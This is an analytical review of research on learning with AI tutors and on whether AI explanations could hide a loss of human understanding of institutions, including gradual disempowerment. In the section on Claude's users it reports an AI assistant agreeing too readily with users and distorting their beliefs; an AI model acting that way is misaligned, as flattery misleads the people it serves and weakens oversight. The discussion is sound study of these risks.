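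The Turkish tutor avoided harm but did not raise exam scores. An AI physics tutor at Harvard did better. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, compared it with a class in which students worked on problems together. Each of 194 students learned one topic from the tutor and another in class. They learned more from the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated. The comparison was demanding because active classes had beaten polished lectures in the earlier Harvard experiment, which Kestin also worked on. The result is good evidence about actual understanding but little evidence about calibration, because feeling engaged is different from judging one's own learning accurately.

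### Six ways to use a coding assistant

Adults learning at work use AI for different reasons than students revising for an exam. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the entire solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read code and find errors in it.

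The AI group averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the other group's average as 67 per cent, but the published difference of 4.15 points out of 27 implies about 65. The AI group did not finish reliably faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the programmers without AI had more practice. They typically ran into three errors, while those with AI ran into one. Some of these errors taught them how Trio works. For example, a programmer who forgets to make the program wait for an operation gets a warning, and fixing the mistake requires understanding the idea of waiting.

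The AI group also rated its own learning lower than the other group rated theirs. Some of its members said they had been "lazy" or still had many gaps in their understanding. Like Melumad and Yun's chatbot users, they knew they had learned less, although they may have underestimated how much less.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and identified six ways of using the assistant.

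| What the programmers did | People | Average quiz score | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then left the code to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had AI check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
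| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the programmers without AI. So AI seems to have done little harm to people who used it to understand the code. But the programmers chose how to use AI, and those who already understood the general ideas may have found it easier to ask good questions. The best result also comes from only two people. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, so leaving the code to AI was a sensible way to follow the instructions.

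Fan reports a similar pattern in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, in which students with AI learned more on average than those without it. The benefits lasted better among students who used AI to explain concepts than among those who used it to generate text.

Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice feel harder but learning last longer, such as having to recall a fact instead of rereading it. Not all extra effort has this effect. Some of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study retyped the AI's code by hand, which took longer than pasting it, but they scored no better. A person can retype code without thinking about what it does.

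Making practice easier can sometimes make it more effective, too. *Is AI making us stupid?*, by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, cites preliminary evidence that people can improve at a task by imitating AI's work, and can keep the improvement when they no longer have AI. Someone who has never seen a good cover letter may learn more from reading one than from struggling through three bad drafts of their own.

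### The average hides a wide range

A single trial can overstate or understate the benefits of AI, so it helps to combine several. In *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, Lai, Lim and colleagues (2026) combined 12 trials, with 955 participants in total, that measured how much students of subjects such as medicine, nursing and dentistry learned from chatbots acting as personal tutors. On average, students with these tutors scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on knowledge tests than students who learned in other ways. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with a chatbot tutor did better than about 70 per cent of the comparison group.

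Lai and colleagues rate the certainty of this result as very low. Students and teachers usually knew who had AI, which could have changed how hard they worked, and results varied greatly between trials. The researchers estimate that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly range from −0.81 to 1.88 standard deviations. The average student with a tutor would do better than only about 21 per cent of the comparison group at the bottom of that range, and about 97 per cent at the top. A nursing school that bought a chatbot because of the average effect could end up with worse results than before.

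The tutors also raised students' confidence, by 0.91 standard deviations across seven trials. This does not show that confidence rose more than knowledge, or that the tutors made students overconfident. The average gains in confidence and knowledge come from different sets of trials, and a standard deviation of confidence is not equivalent to a standard deviation of knowledge. Students who had underestimated their knowledge would also have had good reason to become more confident.

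Most of the trials tested students immediately after they used AI. None measured whether students later treated patients differently or whether those patients were healthier. The average is still useful evidence against the idea that AI always harms learning, but it combines results from tutors that may have taught in very different ways.

### Explaining, attempting and reflecting

The Turkish trial suggests that a tutor can teach people a lot without showing them what they still don't know. Several other methods address the illusion more directly by making people use what they know before they decide they understand.

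Rozenblit and Keil's writing task is the oldest of these. On its own it can improve only calibration, since it teaches people nothing new about zippers. But someone who tries to explain a zipper before asking a chatbot about it may also learn more from the answer. If they got stuck on how the teeth separate, they know to read that part carefully.

Explaining what they have read might improve both people's understanding and their ability to judge how well they understand. Eleftheriou and colleagues found hints of both improvements when a chatbot made people put its answers in their own words, but their experiment was too small to be conclusive.

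The earlier Harvard experiment provides better support for learning by attempting a problem before seeing the answer, but this method's effect on calibration is unclear. AI can make the method more useful by commenting on each attempt. In a trial Fan describes, 968 participants practised communicating with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

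Trying to answer questions can also make people better at judging what they know without helping them learn more, as seems to have happened with Klopukh's fill-in-the-blank study guides. Someone who notices that they have forgotten a word may still not remember it next time.

A third method is to ask people to reflect before they accept an AI answer. In the trial reported in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, 228 students in China answered multiple-choice questions about logic, data and the credibility of information, then consulted ChatGPT and gave a final answer. Before giving their final answer, half of them had to state their own reason for it, identify which part of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluency, and say what would make them reject its recommendation.

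Students who reflected accepted 39.7 per cent of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, while the others accepted 62.4 per cent. Reflection added only about 18 seconds per task. It also lowered students' average confidence in their final answers from 76.1 to 72.3 out of 100, and helped them judge more accurately how much they had relied on ChatGPT.

The published figures behind these results, which would be impressive for 18 seconds' work, contradict each other. Among students who did not reflect, ChatGPT was wrong in 33.7 per cent of tasks. If they accepted 62.4 per cent of its wrong recommendations, they accepted a wrong one in about 21 per cent of all tasks. The paper also reports that their final answers matched ChatGPT's in 59 per cent of tasks, so they must have accepted a right one in about 38 per cent. They could also have been right in the 13 per cent of tasks where they rejected a wrong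 recommendation. That makes at most 51 per cent correct, but the paper reports 72.4 per cent. The figures for students who reflected have the same problem.

Until someone explains the discrepancy, the trial is weak evidence that reflection helps people reject bad advice. Even at face value, the results show only that students were better at judging ChatGPT's answers and more aware of relying on them. They don't show that students understood the subjects better, because the students did not take a later test without ChatGPT.

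Reflection may also be of little use to people who know too little about the subject. A beginner who has misunderstood static equilibrium, for example, may think carefully about a wrong answer and still not see the error. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which 329 students received AI feedback on their work. The odds that a student would revise the work were about three times as high after specific advice as after prompts that only encouraged reflection.

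Methods that leave the checking to the user have had less success. Few people clicked on the source links that Melumad and Yun added to a chatbot's answers, and the evidence that two-sided explanations improve people's judgement is still limited. Requiring people to check may work better. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, told 96 students to verify their information and gave them AI, web search or both. Students with both tools checked sources against each other most often and scored highest when they applied what they had found to a similar task. They still had both tools during that task, so the scores measure how well they worked with the tools rather than what they understood without them.

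### A calculator for words?

People who are relaxed about AI in education often compare it with the pocket calculator. In the 1970s, some teachers feared that calculators would leave children unable to count if the batteries died. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research since then. Across four meta-analyses, calculators and other computer tools generally either did not harm students' mathematical skills or improved them a little. The gains were largest when teachers designed lessons around the calculator. Students who practised with calculators but took tests without them showed little gain and no loss in skill.

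In the same situation, the Turkish students with a plain chatbot did lose something. This does not prove chatbots are worse for learning in general, since teachers have had fifty years to work out how to use calculators and only a few to do the same with chatbots. The tutor that gave hints may be an early equivalent, for chatbots, of the lessons that made calculators useful. But there are also reasons to think the two tools differ.

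Suppose a nurse has to give a 20-kilogram child 15 milligrams of a medicine per kilogram of body weight. The nurse can safely use a calculator to multiply 15 by 20 without knowing how its circuits work. But the nurse needs to know that the dose depends on weight, and to notice the mistake if the screen shows 3,000 instead of 300.

The nurse could paste the prescription and the child's notes into a chatbot and receive the dose with a paragraph explaining it. Voinea and colleagues divide such tasks into setting up the problem, turning the inputs into a result, and interpreting that result. A calculator automates only the second stage, while a language model can take over all three. They add that a chatbot's answer looks complete, whereas a bare number still needs interpreting.

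This difference matters for illusions of understanding as well as for learning. To get the right dose with a calculator, a nurse has to know which numbers to multiply, and one who didn't know would get stuck and notice the gap. With a chatbot, the nurse can get the right dose without knowing this, and may never find out that they don't.

Voinea and colleagues also point out that chatbots are harder to check than calculators, which give the right result whenever the user enters the right numbers. Bastani and colleagues make a similar argument about ChatGPT's unreliability. This was a strong objection to a chatbot that got half of its mathematics problems wrong, but it weakens as AI improves. More accurate chatbots would be safer to depend on, but they wouldn't make their users any better at the task.

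Whether a person can safely leave a task to a tool depends partly on what they want from it. Someone who asks a calculator for 17 times 23 wants the number, and gets it when the calculator shows 391. Someone who asks a chatbot why higher interest rates tend to lower house prices may want to understand this well enough to predict what would happen if rates fell. If they can't do that after reading the answer, they haven't got what they wanted, even if the answer was accurate. But if they only wanted a sentence for a report, they may have lost nothing, as long as they don't later mistake the sentence for their own knowledge.

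People also need to keep up skills they may have to use without AI. Cash and colleagues cite a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before they got an AI detection tool, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it in the three months after. Differences between the patients could explain some of the drop, but lack of practice is a worrying possibility. Cash and colleagues think basic abilities such as working memory are less likely to suffer than particular skills, because decades of research on brain training suggest these abilities are hard to improve or weaken.

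### Why people may not choose the harder way

Most methods that seem to help people learn from AI require them to do more work, but people often use AI to do less. Fan cites an analysis by Anthropic of 574,740 student conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In about 47 per cent of them, students asked for an answer or a piece of work and engaged very little beyond that. Some of these requests were presumably harmless, such as asking Claude to format a bibliography.

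Students often have good reasons to take the easy way. A teacher who marks homework by its answers gives the same mark to a student who worked for an hour and one who pasted the question into a chatbot. Fan also describes a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, which found that students spent less time on problems AI could easily solve after ChatGPT's release. Their scores on unsupervised work rose, while their scores on supervised tests of what they remembered fell. One of the researchers, quoted by FutureEd, calls this "cognitive surrender" and worries that it may be happening in writing and science too.

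Even people who want to learn may choose a less effective method, because the more effective one can feel worse, as active classes did at Harvard. A student comparing two chatbots might think the one that gives a clear answer is a better teacher than the one that keeps asking questions. People who think they already understand have no reason to choose a tool that would test them, so their illusion of understanding is more likely to persist.

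A ban on using AI is difficult to enforce. In an early trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next trial run, after stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did. The researchers solved the problem only by moving to a platform that let them record participants' screens.

The Turkish trial gives some reason for optimism, because students got used to the tutor that wouldn't give them answers. In the first session they most often began by copying out the question, but by the fourth they most often began with their own attempt at an answer. Students with the plain chatbot were still mostly asking for the answer or copying out the question. But a teacher and another staff member were in the room to stop students from opening other websites. Shen and Tamkin note that companies already offer learning modes,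 such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, and a student at home who gets tired of its hints can turn it off.

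## Could AI explanations hide a loss of human understanding of society's institutions?

Students often discover in an exam that they have overrated their understanding. Voters and councillors are rarely tested on how a budget or a benefits system works, so they could overrate theirs for years. If AI systems did much of the work of running public institutions, and people learned about those institutions mainly from AI explanations, they might understand less and less about how they were governed without noticing.

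### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human work. They suspect that this dependence on human work matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

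In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Cafés sell coffee because people want it and have wages to pay for it. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less, so businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes from AI companies with today's "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil and can more easily ignore their citizens. An automated police force would make such a government even less dependent on its citizens.

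Culture is a less obvious case. Stories, customs and ideologies have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that wrote and passed on ideas among themselves would remove that limit.

This could happen without anyone planning it. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one with faster and cheaper AI managers, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people in another. If a government replaced lost wages with benefits, for example, people would have money to spend, but they would rely on the government, which would no longer depend on them. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say. In the worse one, they struggle to afford land and energy because AI systems can use both more profitably.

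### How much of the argument depends on comprehension?

Kulveit and colleagues don't mention human understanding in any of the six core claims that summarise their argument. In their account, people lose influence because institutions stop needing them, which could happen even if people understood those institutions perfectly.

Kulveit and colleagues describe possible futures in which people understand less of the economy and government. In the worse economic version, people resemble farm cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". In the milder political version, citizens find government decisions hard to understand or criticise, and officials who review an AI system's decisions may need other AI systems to help them. In the worse political version, AI writes laws that people can't follow without AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of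 legislation as a rough measure of whether people can still understand it. They also suggest requiring AI systems or their output to be highly understandable, so that people can still navigate law and science unaided.

The paper therefore treats incomprehension mainly as a symptom of lost influence, though one that would make influence harder to regain. It also says that people would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and stop it, mainly because pressure in one area spills into the others, which makes the change hard to resist. It adds that economic growth could mask the shift, but it does not propose that clear explanations would give people an illusion of understanding.

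### The hidden-loss argument

That further step needs an argument of its own:

1. As AI does more of the work of running institutions, people find those institutions harder to follow.
2. People rely more on AI accounts of what the institutions are doing.
3. These accounts raise felt understanding more than actual understanding.
4. People who feel they understand something ask for fewer checks on it.
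5. So people do not notice how much understanding they have lost.

The conclusion also requires that people have no other good way of finding out, such as seeing things go wrong.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a paper about government in 2049, similarly argues that people will trust AI decisions most in areas too complex for them to verify, because the decisions look objective. But people can trust a system without thinking they understand it. Most people trust their bank's software and would readily admit that they don't know how it works.

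### A councillor votes on a budget

Suppose a councillor has to vote on a budget that AI has drafted. The council will raise £97 million, spend £100 million, and cover the gap with £3 million of its £5 million in savings. The remaining £2 million will not cover a gap of the same size next year.

Her actual understanding is the number of questions about the budget, out of 100, that she could answer unaided. Her felt understanding is the number she thinks she could answer. Whenever her felt understanding is below 60, she asks the finance officer to go through the figures with her. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

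| How she learns about the budget | Actual understanding | Felt understanding | Does she ask for a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: reads a budget written by staff | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| After AI: reads an AI summary of the AI-drafted budget | 40 | 70 | No |
| Reads the same summary but realises how little it told her | 40 | 45 | Yes |
| Questions a chatbot about the budget at length | 75 | 75 | No |

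Before AI, a table of savings confuses her, so she asks about it and learns that the money will soon run out. With AI, she reads in the summary that the budget balances without any cuts to services, which is true, and she votes for the budget. Her actual understanding has fallen by only 10 points, but her felt understanding has risen by 20, and this rise stops her from asking. In the third row, she knows just as little but still feels unsure, so she finds out about the savings. In the last row, she doesn't check, but she probably doesn't need to.

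One councillor's mistake may not matter if another councillor asks about the savings. Suppose each of 20 councillors independently has a 10 per cent chance of asking. The chance that at least one asks is then 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. If AI summaries cut each councillor's chance to 2 per cent, the group's chance falls to about 33 per cent. It could fall further if everyone read the same summary, because they would all miss the same thing. But a single councillor who distrusts summaries and reads the whole budget every year would almost guarantee that somebody asked. AI could hide a loss of understanding from a whole society only by misleading nearly everyone who might point it out, which is much harder than misleading the average person.

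### From individuals to institutions

Some evidence suggests that automated institutions are hard to follow. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that government agencies can use AI in ways that weaken their duty to give reasons, keep records and hear appeals. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reviews current cases, including criminal sentencing, where courts acknowledged that the conditions for legitimate use had not been met. These are reasons to worry, but they don't show that institutions become harder to follow as they use more AI. Showing that would require comparing the same institution before and after it increased its use of AI. Software can also record every rule it applies, which a benefits official may not do.

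The prediction is more convincing for AI systems that far exceed human abilities. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that governs better than people because it can reason in ways they cannot. Limiting it to reasoning that people could follow would remove that advantage. A council's budget software doesn't present this dilemma, because an accountant can follow everything in a budget.

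The evidence that people rely on AI summaries and explanations is better, at least for news. Many people now ask chatbots about current affairs, and Google users in Pew's study rarely opened the sources cited in AI summaries. Assuming that they will do the same with council papers is a modest extrapolation.

The whole argument depends on the claim that AI accounts raise people's sense of understanding more than their actual understanding, and this claim has the weakest support. Aslanov and Felmer's chatbot users overrated how well they could explain things like zippers, but Melumad and Yun's users knew they had learned less, and Contractor and Reyes's students judged quite accurately how much AI had helped them. Truss and colleagues studied a case closer to that of an institution. They found that AI-written explanations made people feel they understood other AI systems better, but did not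 test whether people really did. Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. Someone who reads AI summaries of council business for ten years might become steadily more overconfident, or might learn to be careful after a few embarrassing mistakes.

People who feel they understand something may ask for fewer checks. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study were much more likely to accept an answer when they found the reasoning trace helpful. This fits Nguyen's idea that people stop investigating once a subject seems clear, although accepting an answer is not quite the same as declining to check it. Applying this to institutions is a larger leap, because institutions also check things when nobody feels confused. Many organisations have their accounts audited every year, however well their managers think they understand the accounts.

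### What Britain's Consult tool was tested on

The British government already uses AI to summarise what the public thinks. It runs around 600 public consultations a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses. Consult, a tool built by a government team called the Incubator for AI, finds common themes in the responses and sorts each response under one or more of them, so officials can see how often each theme came up. This partly reverses the roles in the hidden-loss argument, because officials are relying on an AI account of the public.

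Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report Consult's first test on a live consultation, about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures in Scotland. Officials checked all the responses and left Consult's themes unchanged in 60 per cent of them. The overall ranking of themes changed little, though on one question the two most common themes swapped places, with their counts going from 318 and 277 to 250 and 329 after corrections. Consult was also poor at identifying responses that raised something outside its list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. The officials later felt that Consult's original, longer list had already covered many of these responses.

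Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a larger test, on a consultation about disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses and spent a median of 19 seconds on each. In the main phase, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged 73 per cent of the time, and Consult's accuracy did not differ between disabled and non-disabled respondents. When two people reviewed the same response, they chose identical themes only 65 per cent of the time, so the report concludes that reviewers agreed with Consult more than with each other.

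That comparison favours Consult, because every reviewer started from Consult's themes and changed only what seemed wrong. If two reviewers each changed the themes for a quarter of the responses, with no overlap, each would agree with Consult 75 per cent of the time but with each other only half the time. A fairer test would have reviewers choose themes before seeing Consult's.

The evaluations measured agreement, theme rankings, bias and speed, but not how well officials understood the public's views. Officials may know that 329 responses raised a theme without knowing what people were afraid of or which compromise they would accept. The Incubator could test this understanding by having some officials use Consult and others read the responses in the usual way, then asking both groups to explain the main objections and predict how people would respond to an amended proposal. Consult might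 well improve officials' understanding, since it draws its themes from every response, whereas officials usually draw them from a sample.

Weak evidence suggests that officials may come to check Consult's work less. The Scottish officials said they would prefer not to check every response, and that they should have trusted Consult's original themes more. They still wanted some human checks, and wanting to save time is not a sign of overconfidence. *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, an announcement by Britain's technology department (DSIT), said that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reviewing every response, though they would still review the themes and how Consult had sorted the responses.

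In the same announcement on the UK government website, the Scottish minister Jenni Minto said her government remained "confident that we have heard the strong views expressed by respondents". Her confidence was reasonable because officials had checked all the responses, but it would have been harder to justify if they had looked only at a dashboard. In a smaller evaluation of the software behind Consult, listed in *Insights*, officials found the themes faster but still had to read all 800 responses to write a full report.

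### What Claude's users approved of

A study of conversations with Claude gives some evidence that people can be misled without noticing. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to check 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for the risk that Claude would distort a user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner.

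About 1 conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, and about 1 in 2,100 showed signs that the user had come to believe something false. About 5 per cent of conversations about society and culture carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds. Beliefs were most often at risk because Claude agreed too readily with what the user already thought, for example that colleagues were spying on them.

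The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users approved more often of conversations with a moderate or severe risk than of others, and also more often when they had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval was lower than usual when they had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, perhaps because many said they regretted it. Users therefore seem to have disapproved of harmful conversations when they noticed the harm but approved of them when they didn't, as the hidden-loss argument would predict.

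However, being told that your colleagues are spying on you is very different from reading a tidy summary of a budget. Sharma and colleagues did not test anyone's understanding of institutions. They also examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether users later changed their minds. Among the conversations that users rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may be because different people were leaving ratings.

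Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to gradual disempowerment. They expect teams of people and AI to outcompete people working alone, and worry that the teams' work will reflect human values less well. Their paper shares two authors with Kulveit and colleagues' paper, so it is not independent support for it.

They also distinguish losing a skill from losing power. In their view, someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered, because that person doesn't need the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. By the same standard, a councillor can safely forget how to add up a budget by hand as long as she can still see that the savings are running out.

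### Did anyone understand these institutions before?

The hidden-loss argument is stronger for specialists than for the general public. Hardly anyone understood their council's budget before chatbots existed, and the 2013 experiment on political extremism showed that people overrated their understanding of public policies without any help from AI. Councils have relied instead on specialists, such as a highways engineer who knows why road repairs will cost £4 million and an accountant who knows where the money will come from. If AI made both estimates and nobody replaced the engineer or the accountant, the council would lose that understanding. However, most of the experiments have tested students and members of the public.

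The same point suggests a defence. Auditors and other experts can understand institutions on everyone else's behalf, and a good auditor would look at the savings even if the summary was clear. This defence could fail if auditors began to rely on the same AI summaries, or lost their skills from lack of practice, as doctors may have after getting an AI tool for detecting bowel growths.

The public might not notice such a loss. In Sloman and Rabb's experiments, people felt they understood an imaginary glowing rock slightly better when they heard that scientists understood it. If residents feel they understand the budget partly because they assume the auditors do, they could keep feeling that way long after the auditors had stopped understanding it. The effect was small, though, and may not carry over to a budget, which matters more to people.

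Overseers can also control some things without fully understanding them. The US Food and Drug Administration oversees more than 1,250 AI devices, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* still rates it highly for its ability to correct mistakes, partly because it has the legal power to recall devices. To recall a faulty heart monitor, officials need to know that it is giving false readings, but not why.

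### Would bad results give it away?

If the councillors miss the problem with the savings, they will discover it next year when the money runs out. This is probably the best reply to the hidden-loss argument, because bad results can alert people who feel they understand everything. It works well when the harm is quick and obvious, but less well if, for example, a benefits system wrongly rejects one applicant in 500 and each person wrongly rejected assumes the decision was correct. Even when people notice a failure, they may not be able to fix it if nobody still understands the system.

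The loss of understanding can still matter if the results stay good for decades, because people disagree about which results are good. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes judging by results as the strongest case for letting AI govern. Most airline passengers don't know how a plane works, and they are right to fly anyway, but they rarely disagree about landing safely. Some residents would rather pay higher taxes than use up the savings, and they can't argue for that if they don't know it was an option.

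AI could also make such choices easier to see. An opposition councillor could ask a chatbot which parts of the budget depend on money that won't be there next year, and get an answer in seconds. Tutoring trials suggest that AI can improve actual understanding, at least when students use it to work through a problem. If enough people questioned budgets this way, councils might find it harder to hide bad news. That would depend largely on whether people thought to ask and whether the council had published the figures.

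### Understanding without power

Residents can help vote out a council without understanding its budget, and understanding the budget doesn't let them change it if they have no vote. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human agency as the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. It adds that depending on AI doesn't necessarily take this ability away.

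The future that Kulveit and colleagues fear could arrive even if nobody had an illusion of understanding. People might see what was happening but be unable to stop it because governments and companies no longer needed their work. People could also lose their understanding of institutions but keep their power over them. Illusions of understanding would matter most in the early stages, when people could still strike or vote for different policies if they realised they were losing influence.

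Even people who realise that they don't understand an institution might not change their opinion of it. In Crawford and Ruscio's experiments, people who discovered how little they understood a policy kept the same opinion of it. Voters who learned that they didn't understand an AI-run benefits system might go on supporting it because their payments arrived on time.

### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence are implausible because they treat people as onlookers. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss of influence leads to further losses, but neglect how people might slow the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone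 on strike over AI. Countries also differ in their laws and in how well they protect workers, so Jedlička expects them to take different paths.

Jedlička thinks the upheaval could come before the technology does. If enough people believe that extremely powerful AI is coming, their reaction could change how companies develop it or stop them from developing it. The paper calls this a "social singularity".

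Resistance seems likely, and Kulveit and colleagues say little about it. But Jedlička does not estimate how effective it would be, and accepts that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect and that some paths could still end in disempowerment. The examples also involve losses that were easy to notice. A weaver who lost his wages to a power loom would have noticed within a week, but a resident who gradually stops understanding the council's budget may feel no worse off.

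Jedlička stresses that people react to what they believe is happening, which may not be true. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is about to. Similarly, people might rebel against AI in government because they wrongly think they have lost control, or stay calm because an AI account has wrongly led them to believe they haven't. People also often distrust institutions they don't understand. A loss of understanding would probably stay hidden longest in a society where people were comfortable and services worked well, as in the milder version of gradual disempowerment.

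### A minimum level of understanding

*Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, proposes that people responsible for an AI system's work should have to keep a minimum level of understanding, which would depend on the job. This would mean being able to check whether an answer is right and not merely plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it when something goes wrong, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Being very good at one of these would not make up for lacking another.

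They recommend testing these abilities from time to time without AI. Doctors, for instance, might look for planted errors in patients' records, and programmers for planted bugs. Similarly, a council could give its finance committee a practice budget that uses up most of the savings and see whether anyone notices. This would address the hidden-loss argument because the committee would take the test on a fixed date, whether or not its members felt confused.

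Lin and colleagues argue that better AI would not remove the need for such tests. If an AI system rarely fails, the people in charge get little practice at catching its mistakes, and may not realise they have lost the ability until they need it. Explanations don't solve this, because someone can follow an explanation without being able to work out the reasoning alone. In response to the complaint that tests and checks would slow everyone down, Lin and colleagues suggest keeping them short and using them mainly when a case is unusual or the stakes are high.

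They do not say how much understanding is enough, and their detailed examples come from software, healthcare and education, not government. They also claim that human oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the minimum, but they offer no measurements of this. The doctors who may have lost practice found growths in fewer patients than before, which is a worrying decline but not a collapse. If understanding usually declines gradually, somebody has to choose the minimum, like the pass mark in a driving test, though it could still be useful.

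A pass mark would suit officials and auditors better than the elected councillors they advise, since voters are entitled to choose someone who is bad at reading budgets. Lin and colleagues say that when people can't reach the minimum, an institution should redesign the AI tool, narrow the person's role, or give the responsibility to someone who can reach it. They object to keeping the person in place just to have somebody to blame. A council that followed this advice might let AI draft its budget, but would pay at least a few people to understand it well enough to explain the savings to everyone else.
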